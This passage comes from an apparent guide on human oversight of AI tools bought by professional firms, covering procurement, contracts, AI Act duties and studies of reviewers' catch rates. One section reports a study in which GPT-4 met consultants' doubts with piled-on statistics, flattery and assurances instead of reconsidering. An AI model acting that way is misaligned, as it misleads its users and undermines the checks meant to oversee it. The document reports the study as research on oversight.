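The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions to assess themselves, is more useful here, though the EDPS warns that it is not a formal compliance test. Part of it applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals, and includes training on known failures, decisions that people can trace to their grounds, confidence scores and plain-language reasons. The rest applies where staff can intervene, and includes an easy-to-reach override button, a limit on each person's workload, and authority to halt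 the whole system without fear of reprisal.

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) turns the checklist into questions for buyers, such as whether they can reconstruct the path to a decision and whether the software records the reasons for overrides. A tool that reads building documents may decide nothing about individuals, but its reviewer needs much of the same support:

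| What the firm needs | How it helps the reviewer | What to try before buying |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | She looks harder where the tool is weak | Ask for three recent errors that customers reported |
| Instructions for use | She knows which documents the tool can handle | Give them to a surveyor who missed the sales demonstration |
| Logs the firm can export | She can show which version produced an output and what she changed | Export the log of one job and open it without the supplier's software |
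| Source references | She can open the passage behind each finding | Open 20 references and count the wrong ones |
| Notice of model changes | She knows when her experience of the tool may be out of date | Ask to see last year's notices |
| A switch for each feature | She can avoid a faulty feature and keep the rest | Turn one off during the trial |

DLA Piper warn buyers not to treat the supplier's documentation as the complete answer, because only the firm can give the surveyor enough time to use an override button that the supplier provides.

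The EDPS also says that a system should not go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. This is stricter than the FRC's approach to board minutes, where the firm can accept more mistakes because the auditor reads the minutes anyway. The stricter rule makes sense for decisions about individuals, because they bear the consequences when a reviewer misses an error. Even for building documents, a firm whose surveyors correct every third output should consider whether the system is worth its price.

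### Trying the tool on the firm's own work

RICS requires the firm to record how far anyone has tested the system in practice. Recording that nobody had tested it would meet the literal requirement but would be hard to defend, because a trial is the best evidence the firm can get of how the system handles the firm's own documents. The firm can design the trial much as it would for a system it built, using cases with known answers and reporting the results for difficult cases separately.

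Testing a bought tool also sends documents to the supplier. Pullinger and Rowlands forbid firms to upload private and confidential data to an AI system without the express prior written consent of the affected stakeholders. The firm must also take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the upload poses no unacceptable risk, so it needs the supplier's answers on data protection before the trial starts. Old reports may contain a client's commercial secrets even with names removed, so the firm should ask past clients for permission or use public documents.

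### Contract terms

In *Financial services firms need to secure oversight of suppliers' AI use*, the law firm Pinsent Masons advises buyers to ask for evidence of how the supplier controls its AI rather than for its code or full datasets. It suggests records of how the supplier manages and validates its models, validation summaries, and monitoring results that would reveal drift (a change in performance over time). Suppliers typically resist disclosing their algorithms, and customers often don't need them.

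Pinsent Masons also recommend that suppliers notify customers of serious model failures, suspected exposure of customer data and changes to AI tools that could affect the service. Suppliers should also report AI outputs that turn out to be wrong after they have gone into finished work. This may be the most valuable term for a professional firm, because the firm might have to reopen old jobs.

The *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes clauses on the underlying model, incident notices, human oversight, logging and a "circuit breaker" for intervening in the system or disengaging it. It also makes terms unenforceable if the seller has a user accept them by clicking "I agree". A private firm could borrow that clause so that a trainee's click doesn't bind it to new terms on what the supplier may do with client data.

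However, the template is more than 170 pages long, and a small firm buying a standard licence may be unable to negotiate. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* notes that even the light version of the EU's voluntary model clauses may be excessive for many purchases. A small firm could instead ask for a one-page letter promising notice of model changes, exportable logs and a way to switch each feature on or off. If the supplier refuses, the firm can record the refusal as another gap.

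For high-risk systems, contracts will still matter after the AI Act's duties start in December 2027. Under the adopted text of the Digital Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026), the grace period for older systems depends on when the supplier first put that type and model on the EU market. A firm could therefore buy a candidate-ranking tool in 2029 from a supplier that does not have to meet the new requirements, as long as the design has not changed significantly. The firm should ask the supplier for the dates of the first EU sale and the last significant design change.

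### A purchase with two answers missing

A firm of five surveyors wants a tool that reads the documents on a commercial building and lists points to investigate before an inspection. A licence costs £6,000 a year. The firm sends the supplier the six RICS questions, and the supplier answers four of them.

The supplier estimates the electricity used per 1,000 pages and names the two building surveyors who advised its engineers. It says it deletes uploads after 30 days and does not train on them. It limits its liability to one year's fees. It cannot answer the questions on training data and individuals' permissions, because the company that made the model has not given it that information. The firm asks again in writing and gets the same reply.

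With its clients' written consent, the firm runs the tool on the documents from 40 finished jobs, in which its surveyors had identified 200 important points. The tool finds 184 of them, or 92%. It finds 157 of the 160 points in typed documents, but only 27 of the 40 in scanned or handwritten ones. The firm then completes its log of gaps:

| Missing answer | Risk to the firm | Compensating check | Result |
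|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and diversity of the training data | The tool may miss points in documents unlike those used in training | Trial on 40 jobs, with separate results for scanned and handwritten pages | Amber: surveyors must read scanned and handwritten pages themselves |
| Permissions for individuals' data | Someone may bring a claim over the model, or the supplier may have to withdraw it at short notice | The supplier agrees in writing to cover claims, up to its usual limit, and the firm keeps its manual checklist | Amber: the firm can work without the tool, but the legal risk remains |

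The trial fills much of the first gap, because the firm wanted the training data mainly to predict how the tool would perform. No trial can show whether individuals gave permission, so the firm can only reduce the consequences if they did not.

The answer on liability is complete but unhelpful, because a missed asbestos warning could cost far more than £6,000. Surveyors will therefore also read every asbestos and fire report in full. The firm asks its insurer whether its professional indemnity policy covers work done with AI, since RICS requires the terms of engagement to state the extent of that cover if the information is available.

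The firm approves the tool for six months, for typed documents other than asbestos and fire reports. Surveyors must open the passage behind each finding. On a typical job they now read about 110 pages instead of 300. They may miss a point in the other 190 pages that the tool omits. The firm records that it accepts this risk because the three omissions in typed documents were all minor servicing dates. It will suspend the tool if an omission turns out to be serious.

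### Watching for updates

A buyer may be unable to delay an update until it has tested the new version. The EDPS recommends reassessing human oversight whenever the system changes, because a change in its logic can make the overseers' earlier training obsolete. The five surveyors have learned to distrust the tool's reading of handwriting. If the next version reads handwriting well but skips tables, they will still be checking the handwriting and could miss the skipped tables.

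Each time the supplier announces a new model, the firm should repeat part of its trial and tell the surveyors what has changed. It can also check for unannounced updates by running the same five sets of documents every month. The results will vary a little even if the model hasn't changed, so one different answer doesn't show that there was an update, but new omissions in several sets would be a good reason to call the supplier.

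### AI that the firm did not choose

An update can add AI to software the firm already has. For example, the firm's document storage program might start to show an automatic summary above every report. A surveyor who reads the summary first may let it shape her inspection, even though nobody decided to use AI. The RICS rules on due diligence cover AI embedded in a larger product, but they apply before a purchase, and the firm bought this program years ago. The firm must still complete the usual written assessment before its surveyors rely on the summaries. The simplest precaution is to switch off new AI features until someone has assessed them, and to have whoever installs updates read the release notes.

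Subcontractors may use AI without the firm noticing. A drone company might photograph a roof 900 times, use AI to find cracked tiles and send the surveyor only the six pictures that show the worst damage. To address this in its contracts, a firm can start from Australia's model clauses for services in which the seller uses AI. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*, the seller must get the buyer's approval, check that AI outputs are accurate and reliable, and keep detailed records of its AI use. A consultancy or law firm that works for the Australian government may have to accept the same terms.

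The clauses need some changes before a surveying firm copies them. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* points out that the duty to hand over records lasts only while the supplier is using AI for the buyer. A client might complain about the roof three years later, so the firm should extend that duty. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) object that the clauses ignore the buyer's part in using AI safely, such as supplying the data. If the surveyor sends the drone company the plan of the wrong roof, the company's checks on its AI may not reveal the mistake.

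The firm knows least about tools that staff use without approval. It has not questioned the supplier or tested the tool, and it may have no access to the logs. A surveyor who pastes a client's damp report into a free chatbot has probably also put the firm in breach of the RICS rule on uploads. If the firm bans such tools without offering an alternative, staff will probably keep using them without saying so. The firm may learn more by providing an approved tool for common tasks and letting staff report other tools without punishment.

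Training helps too. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as amended in the text from the Council of the European Union, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

### When the buyer becomes a provider

A buyer can take on the provider's much heavier duties under the AI Act by changing a system or its use. Article 25(1), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, treats a firm as the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

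- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

This article applies to a consultancy that puts its logo on a candidate-ranking tool, which is high-risk, but not to a surveying firm that puts its logo on the document-review tool, which is not high-risk. A contract may allocate the consultancy's duties differently.

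Whether a modification is substantial depends largely on what the provider covered in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer then starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in their performance reviews and adds video analysis. These changes are probably substantial if the assessment did not anticipate them. The answer is less clear if the retailer only uses the provider's own settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist threshold. A buyer should therefore ask which settings the assessment covered.

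Repurposing requires no technical change to the original system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a general chatbot to build a tool that ranks CVs, and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If its recruiters rank candidates themselves but ask the chatbot to summarise and compare CVs, it is uncertain whether the company becomes a provider. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. Companies including Microsoft and Apple gave support or input to the series that published his work and may have an interest in a high threshold, but the Act's wording leaves this case open. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions in June 2026.

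The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, left the three triggers unchanged but specified the original provider's duties to the new one. The original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, where the new provider needs these to comply. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk.

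A firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on a chatbot with such an exclusion could therefore have all of a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the documents it needs to meet them. To prevent this, the firm can list in its AI register the uses that each supplier excludes, so that staff see them before building anything.

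## How often people miss AI errors

Every form of review described so far depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs she notices. The surveying firm assumed that its surveyors would notice two in three of the lease tool's errors but had no evidence for that figure. Researchers have come closest to measuring a catch rate in medicine, where qualified people with training in AI still missed many errors. Evidence on lawyers and auditors is much thinner.

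### Physicians given wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three patients.

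Three physicians then scored the participants' reasoning without knowing who had received which suggestions. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones. Participants put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the second group also received three good ones. If that group did as well as the first on the patients with good suggestions, it put the right diagnosis first for only about 62% of the patients with wrong ones, or 54% using the researchers' adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The 62% figure is slightly below the two in three that the surveying firm assumed, and it may still be too high. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some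 of the right answers probably came from people who never saw the error.

Every participant could use AI, so the trial can't show whether bad AI advice is worse than none. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues compared the two. According to Physician's Weekly, clinicians in that study were right 73.0% of the time on their own. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also explained its predictions, accuracy recovered by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The trial in Pakistan later found a similar weakness in physicians using a chatbot, even though they had been trained to question it.

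### Consultants who questioned the answer

Randazzo and colleagues studied what happens when a reviewer who doubts an AI output asks the system whether it is sure. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in the study used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts.

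When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If she pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. It then used a wider mix of arguments. Each further question therefore gave her more text to read, all of it supporting the answer she doubted.

The study shows how GPT-4 responded when consultants checked its output, but Walsh does not report how many consultants gave in, so the study provides no catch rate. Accounts also differ on the study's size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, and the accounts may differ because only 72 of them tried to check the output. Downes, a critic of the study, notes that GPT-4 dates from 2023. He also doubts that the task had a correct answer, and says a business student might defend her recommendation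 to a professor in much the same way.

The objection about the model's age is fair, because newer models may respond differently. The other objection is weaker, because an earlier trial at BCG used a similar task that did have a correct answer. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants to work with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

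A surveyor who doubts a rent review date should therefore open the lease instead of asking the tool again.

### Overseers who saw a biased system

Some errors, such as discrimination, are hard to see in a single output. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

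People may also defer to a result because AI produced it. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed AI had given it. In a professional firm, a partner might similarly correct a trainee's figure but let the software's figure stand.

### When the reviewer makes things worse

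A reviewer can catch most of a tool's errors and still make the work worse. Suppose the lease tool gets 95 of 100 dates right. A surveyor corrects three of the five wrong dates but also changes four right ones. She has caught 60% of the errors, but only 94 dates are now right. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce its own inaccuracies and biases. They would judge the most demanding kind of oversight by whether the person and the system do better together than either would alone.

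*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. They were less accurate on decisions but did better on tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two tended to hurt performance where AI was better than people and improve it where AI was not. This is likely because people who are better at the task than the system can tell when to overrule it, while those who are worse are often guessing.

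*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that the AI alone outscored physicians using it. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists, who did not automatically do better with an AI tool.

A lawyer working with AI could fall short of the meta-analysis's benchmark and still do better than she would alone. The findings are also hard to apply to professional work, which often mixes creative tasks with decisions. Combining people with AI tends to produce gains on creative tasks, such as drafting a lease memo, and losses on decisions, such as judging whether the memo states the law correctly.

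### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a legal scholar, took the argument further in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. In passages quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but that there is no evidence that adding a person improves the result. The requirement may still satisfy lawyers and the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed system and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green concludes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

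Whether this criticism applies to a professional firm depends partly on what the firm would do without the reviewer. Suppose a firm's surveyors get 1% of dates wrong when they read leases by hand. The firm then switches to a tool that gets 2% wrong, with a surveyor who catches 60% of its errors. Now 0.8% of the dates clients receive are wrong, slightly fewer than before. If the tool gets 5% wrong, clients receive 2% wrong, twice as many as before, and the promise of human review has helped the firm justify a worse service. But if the firm would have used the tool anyway, having a surveyor check its output is clearly better than having no one check it.

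Green was writing about government agencies. A professional firm has more reason to make its oversight work because it is easier to sue and may face questions from insurers and a regulator. But these pressures operate mainly after someone has discovered an error, so they do little about a bias or an omission that no client notices.

### What employers and firms report

The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers that use automation in recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. All of them volunteered, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, so they may be more careful than average. Even so, the ICO concluded in its *Key findings* that some may treat a tool as supporting a decision that it is actually making. This problem was most noticeable when employers rejected applicants, because reviewing each one properly would use up much of the time the tool had saved. Chambers quotes a stronger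 version of the finding, that "many" employers were likely relying on solely automated decisions.

Many of these employers lacked the legal safeguards because they did not think they were making automated decisions. A few regularly reviewed their results for bias. The ICO examined processes rather than outcomes, so its findings show that people sometimes had no opportunity to catch errors, but not how many errors they missed.

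Organisations' survey answers are more reassuring. In the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of AI adopters say they check automated outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report no oversight. But a report of checking doesn't show how careful the check was, since the recruiter who rejected 300 applicants in ten minutes could truthfully have said she checked the tool's output.

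Professional firms also describe review as a normal part of the work. Solon and McBurney report on King's College London research based on interviews with senior managers and partners at 11 professional firms around the world. Many of the firms follow a "20-60-20 rule", in which people do the first 20% of a task by framing the problem and writing the prompts, AI does the middle 60%, and people do the last 20% by assessing the output. The interviews show that these firms rely on this final review to catch mistakes, but they did not measure how well it works.

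### A company that doubled its output

Software companies offer better field evidence, because their systems record who reviewed each code change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double completed code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached it after ten months, although the researchers could attribute only about a 50% increase to each developer's own use of AI.

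| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

The percentages don't account for growth in the total number of changes. For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 after it. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People therefore did more detailed reviewing in total, but it covered a smaller share of the work.

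The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly after human review was reduced. One might expect it to have risen if review had been catching many serious errors. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their findings are a useful corrective to the medical experiments because they come from developers using AI in their actual work for many months.

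The rate at which users reverse an AI tool's changes is a poor measure of missed errors, because it counts an error only if someone notices it and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 changes. Reviewers catch 60, and users later find and reverse 20 of the 40 that get through. The company then adopts a better tool that makes only 60 errors in 1,000 changes, but hurried reviewers catch just 20 of them. Again, 40 get through and users reverse 20. The reversal rate is unchanged, although the share of errors that reviewers catch has fallen from 60% to 33%.

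For the users in that example, nothing has got worse. A firm may reasonably accept weaker human review if better models and AI reviewers make up for it. The risk is that the firm will credit its human reviewers with a result that came from the tool, then rely on them for a new task where the tool is worse.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Errors in professional services can take even longer to appear. A crashing program may attract complaints the same day, but a landlord may not discover a missed rent review for years. A firm that counts withdrawn memos or client complaints will learn mostly about errors that are easy to notice.

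### Fluent text no longer signals care

A clumsy paragraph in a trainee's memo often shows the partner where the trainee was out of her depth, but an AI draft may be equally polished whether the law in it is right or wrong. In the opinion piece *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, Farrell (2026) argues that this uniform polish makes it much harder for an accountant to find the parts that need scrutiny. The physicians in Pakistan faced the same problem, because the deliberate errors came in the same kind of advice as the correct suggestions.

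### Errors become rare

If 2% of AI summaries contain a serious error, a surveyor who checks nine a week will meet one about every six weeks. If a better model reduces this to 0.2%, she will meet one about once a year, after reading some 500 summaries. According to BCG, people commonly find no errors in the first outputs, come to trust the system, and then check it only briefly or stop checking.

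Paying people to stay alert becomes more expensive as an AI tool improves, according to research by Bastani and Cachon in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a surveyor values at £10, the check always finds any error, and she earns a bonus only when she finds one. The bonus would have to be at least £500 per error at a 2% error rate, and £5,000 at 0.2%. If the bonus were her only motivation, it would be rational for her to skip the check for anything less.

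People may become more cautious after encountering an AI error. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. The experience might have worried them, but students who check more are also more likely to find invented citations.

### Time is short

AI speeds up drafting much more than it speeds up reading. If five associates each produce two memos a day instead of one, their partner has to review ten memos instead of five in the same hours. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled, so most of the extra changes received the lightest kind of review.

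Other software projects show a similar pattern. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes and 46% on other changes, so the pressure on reviewers may also affect work that involved no AI. In a survey of code reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said that they had more to review and that low-effort AI submissions from newcomers added to the pressure.

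### Skills fade

The FRC warns of an erosion of expertise, which would leave reviewers less able to spot errors. This erosion may begin with junior staff. Solon and McBurney found senior partners using AI for tasks that junior staff used to do, which gives juniors fewer chances to learn by experience.

The experimental evidence is more encouraging. In a 2026 trial, researchers at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 law students a series of legal tasks. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other used it only for a final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Students who used it early did better later, even after they lost access to it, as one of the researchers explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. AI seems to have helped them understand the material. But a short series of tasks can't show how relying on AI for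 ten years affects a lawyer, and these students had already learned to analyse law without it.

### Rejecting costs more than accepting

A surveyor can accept a summary with one click. If she rejects it, she may have to write her own, explain the delay and perhaps persuade a manager that the firm's expensive tool was wrong. If she rejects a good summary, her colleagues will see the wasted hour. If she accepts a bad one, nobody may notice for years. She therefore has a reason to accept a doubtful output even when she has the skill and time to check it. (An AI agent that asks for approval many times a day adds to the temptation.)

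Questioning the AI also made more work for the consultants at BCG, because it responded each time with another long defence of its answer. The hiring and lending professionals in the European Commission's study wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Without it, they relied on what they thought their company wanted.

### From experiments to professional practice

A licence does not prevent these mistakes, since the physicians in Pakistan were all licensed. Lawyers evidently make them too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, although some came from people representing themselves. That total can't show how often lawyers catch invented citations, because nobody knows how many they removed before filing.

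Experiments may make professionals look more careless than they are. Participants treat fictitious patients or advise fictitious companies, so their mistakes have no real consequences. They usually can't ask a colleague or return to the case later. Researchers also choose serious, plausible errors, while some real errors are obvious.

In other ways, the experiments may understate how often people miss errors. The physicians saw errors in three cases out of six, so they had more reason to be suspicious than someone who has just read 200 correct summaries. They also knew that researchers were watching. Models have improved since these studies, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. But the problem persisted with a newer model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with ChatGPT-5.1, physicians who saw warnings about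 the model's accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw its advice alone.

How often people miss an error probably depends more on the type of error than on the profession. A surveyor with enough time should catch most misread dates by opening the cited clause, but a physician can't look up the right diagnosis for a fictitious patient. The medical results may be a better guide to how often people miss omissions and legal arguments that are plausible but wrong.

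The surveying firm therefore can't substitute a published figure for the share of errors its own surveyors catch. If its tool gets 20 of every 1,000 dates wrong, surveyors who catch 90% of the errors will leave 2 for clients to find, and those who catch half will leave 10.

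## Setting up a review that finds errors, and testing it

Suppose the surveying firm grows until its lease tool finds 1,000 rent review dates a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Its surveyors spend six minutes checking each date, or 100 hours a month, and notice 70% of the errors. They correct 14 wrong dates and miss 6, which reach clients. The firm could try to catch more errors by giving surveyors more time, organising the check differently or adding an AI checker. To find out whether any of these changes works, it has to measure the catch rate.

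### What the reviewer's time buys

Reviewers find more errors in a longer check, but fewer in each minute than in the one before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a steady search, in which a reviewer finds the same share of the remaining errors every minute. Under this model, surveyors who catch 70% of errors in six minutes would catch about 45% in the first three and 45% of the rest in the next three.

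| Minutes per date | Hours per month | Catch rate | Wrong dates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 200 | 91% | 2 |
| 6 | 100 | 70% | 6 |
| 3 | 50 | 45% | 11 |
| 1 | 17 | 18% | 16 |

Reviewers find nine errors in the first 50 hours and five more in the next 50, which is ten hours for each additional error. That time is worth spending if a missed rent review would cost a landlord years of higher rent, but it would be a lot of time to spend finding a misfiled photograph.

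A real check may get worse faster than this. If a surveyor needs two minutes to open the lease and find the clause, a three-minute check leaves her one minute to read it. She would catch about 26% of the errors, and 15 would reach clients. The firm would do better to give half the dates the full six minutes and leave the rest unchecked, which would let 13 errors through. If surveyors could pick out the half that contained 80% of the errors, about 9 would get through.

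Review time per output can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. In *Mind the Gap*, McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues (2026) expect a smaller group of senior professionals to review much more AI output with no matching increase in capacity. If the firm's surveyors had to check 2,000 dates in the same 100 hours, they would leave 22 errors instead of 6.

A better tool does not necessarily help clients either. If the error rate fell to 1% and the firm halved the review time, between 5 and 6 wrong dates would still get through. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against the harm from errors behaves in much the same way. As the AI improves, she works faster but lets through the same number of errors per 1,000 outputs, until the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worth the effort.

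Protecting the time means scheduling the 100 hours in surveyors' diaries and including them in the price of the work. It also means not rewarding speed, since Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage people to accept AI outputs quickly. The evidence on how much this helps is limited. Lijo's curve is a model, and his experiment used an AI reviewer, which checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when given the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People may respond differently, but a firm loses little by telling its surveyors the error rate it measured.

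### Designing the check

Evidence is mixed on the common recommendation that a reviewer form her own view before she sees the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult an AI system either from the start or only after answering by themselves. Those who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. The AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. However, the AI alone scored higher than either group, so the trial mostly shows the effect of good advice and is less useful to a firm that wants to know what happens when the advice is wrong.

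In the same trial, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Its instructions were to assess the case independently, but its assessments seemed to shift towards the physicians' answers. A surveyor who wants a second opinion from an AI system should therefore leave her own opinion out of the prompt.

Forming a view first also takes time. A surveyor who works out every rent review date before looking at the tool's answer has done the whole job by hand. The method is more practical for finding omissions. An associate could spend five minutes listing the issues she expects in a lease memo, then check which ones the draft leaves out.

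Better evidence supports checking an output against its sources. In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), Rafael Patron describes a partner who receives a research note with six real, correctly cited authorities. The partner checks the citations, finds the conclusion convincing and signs off the note. The note could still rest on a misreading of the facts, apply the wrong legal test or omit the point that would have changed the advice. To test it, the partner would have to read the cases with the client's facts in mind.

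What the screen shows can make errors easier or harder to find. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. On the sentences an AI fact-checker was least sure about, they were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw its search results and quotations. Adding its reasoning, verdict and confidence score removed the benefit, because people followed the verdict when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with more practised participants, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdict with the confidence score made people less accurate. The participants were not professionals checking work in their own field, but the design is easy to copy. The lease tool could show the surveyor the clause first and reveal the tool's date only after she has entered her own.

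Firms often split a check into named questions, which is sensible but poorly tested. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI drafts, some with planted errors. Participants first answered questions about the AI's assumptions, "what if" questions, both or neither. The assumptions group accepted fewer bad drafts than the "what if" group, but not significantly fewer than the group with no questions. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers found the assumptions group less accurate than the group with no questions, and answering both sets did not help.

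Those questions were about the AI's plan. A firm can instead ask a surveyor questions about the lease that she has to look up, such as "Does any later deed change the review date?" It can base these questions on the tool's known failures and test whether they raise the catch rate.

A second reviewer should catch many of the errors the first one misses, but fewer if both find the same errors hard. If two surveyors each catch 70% of the 20 wrong dates independently, 9% get past both, or about 2. If instead both catch ten obvious errors and each catches 40% of the other ten, each still catches 70% overall, but together they miss about 4. In Jain and colleagues' study, taking the majority view of several people raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. The second surveyor should not see the first one's conclusion, or she may simply agree with it.

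Finally, the reviewer has to know the subject. Kingsley Napley (2026) summarise the FRC's guidance as requiring reviewers who are competent to identify deficiencies, apply professional scepticism, understand the tool's main risks and stay alert to automation bias. Practice also seems to help. Without any assistance, the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' participants rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between rounds, although the researchers did not set out to compare practised people with a control group. Expertise alone is not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan missed many planted errors.

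### AI that checks AI

*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some business leaders already use one AI system to check another's output. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The AI reviewers also raised many false alarms.

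Different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one test with three wrong options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge shared errors, and that combining them brought only small gains.

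Models are especially poor at spotting their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six open models questions about medical images, then asked each model to check its answers. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. When a model answered again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. The researchers got better results from a narrower test, in which the model identified a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer.

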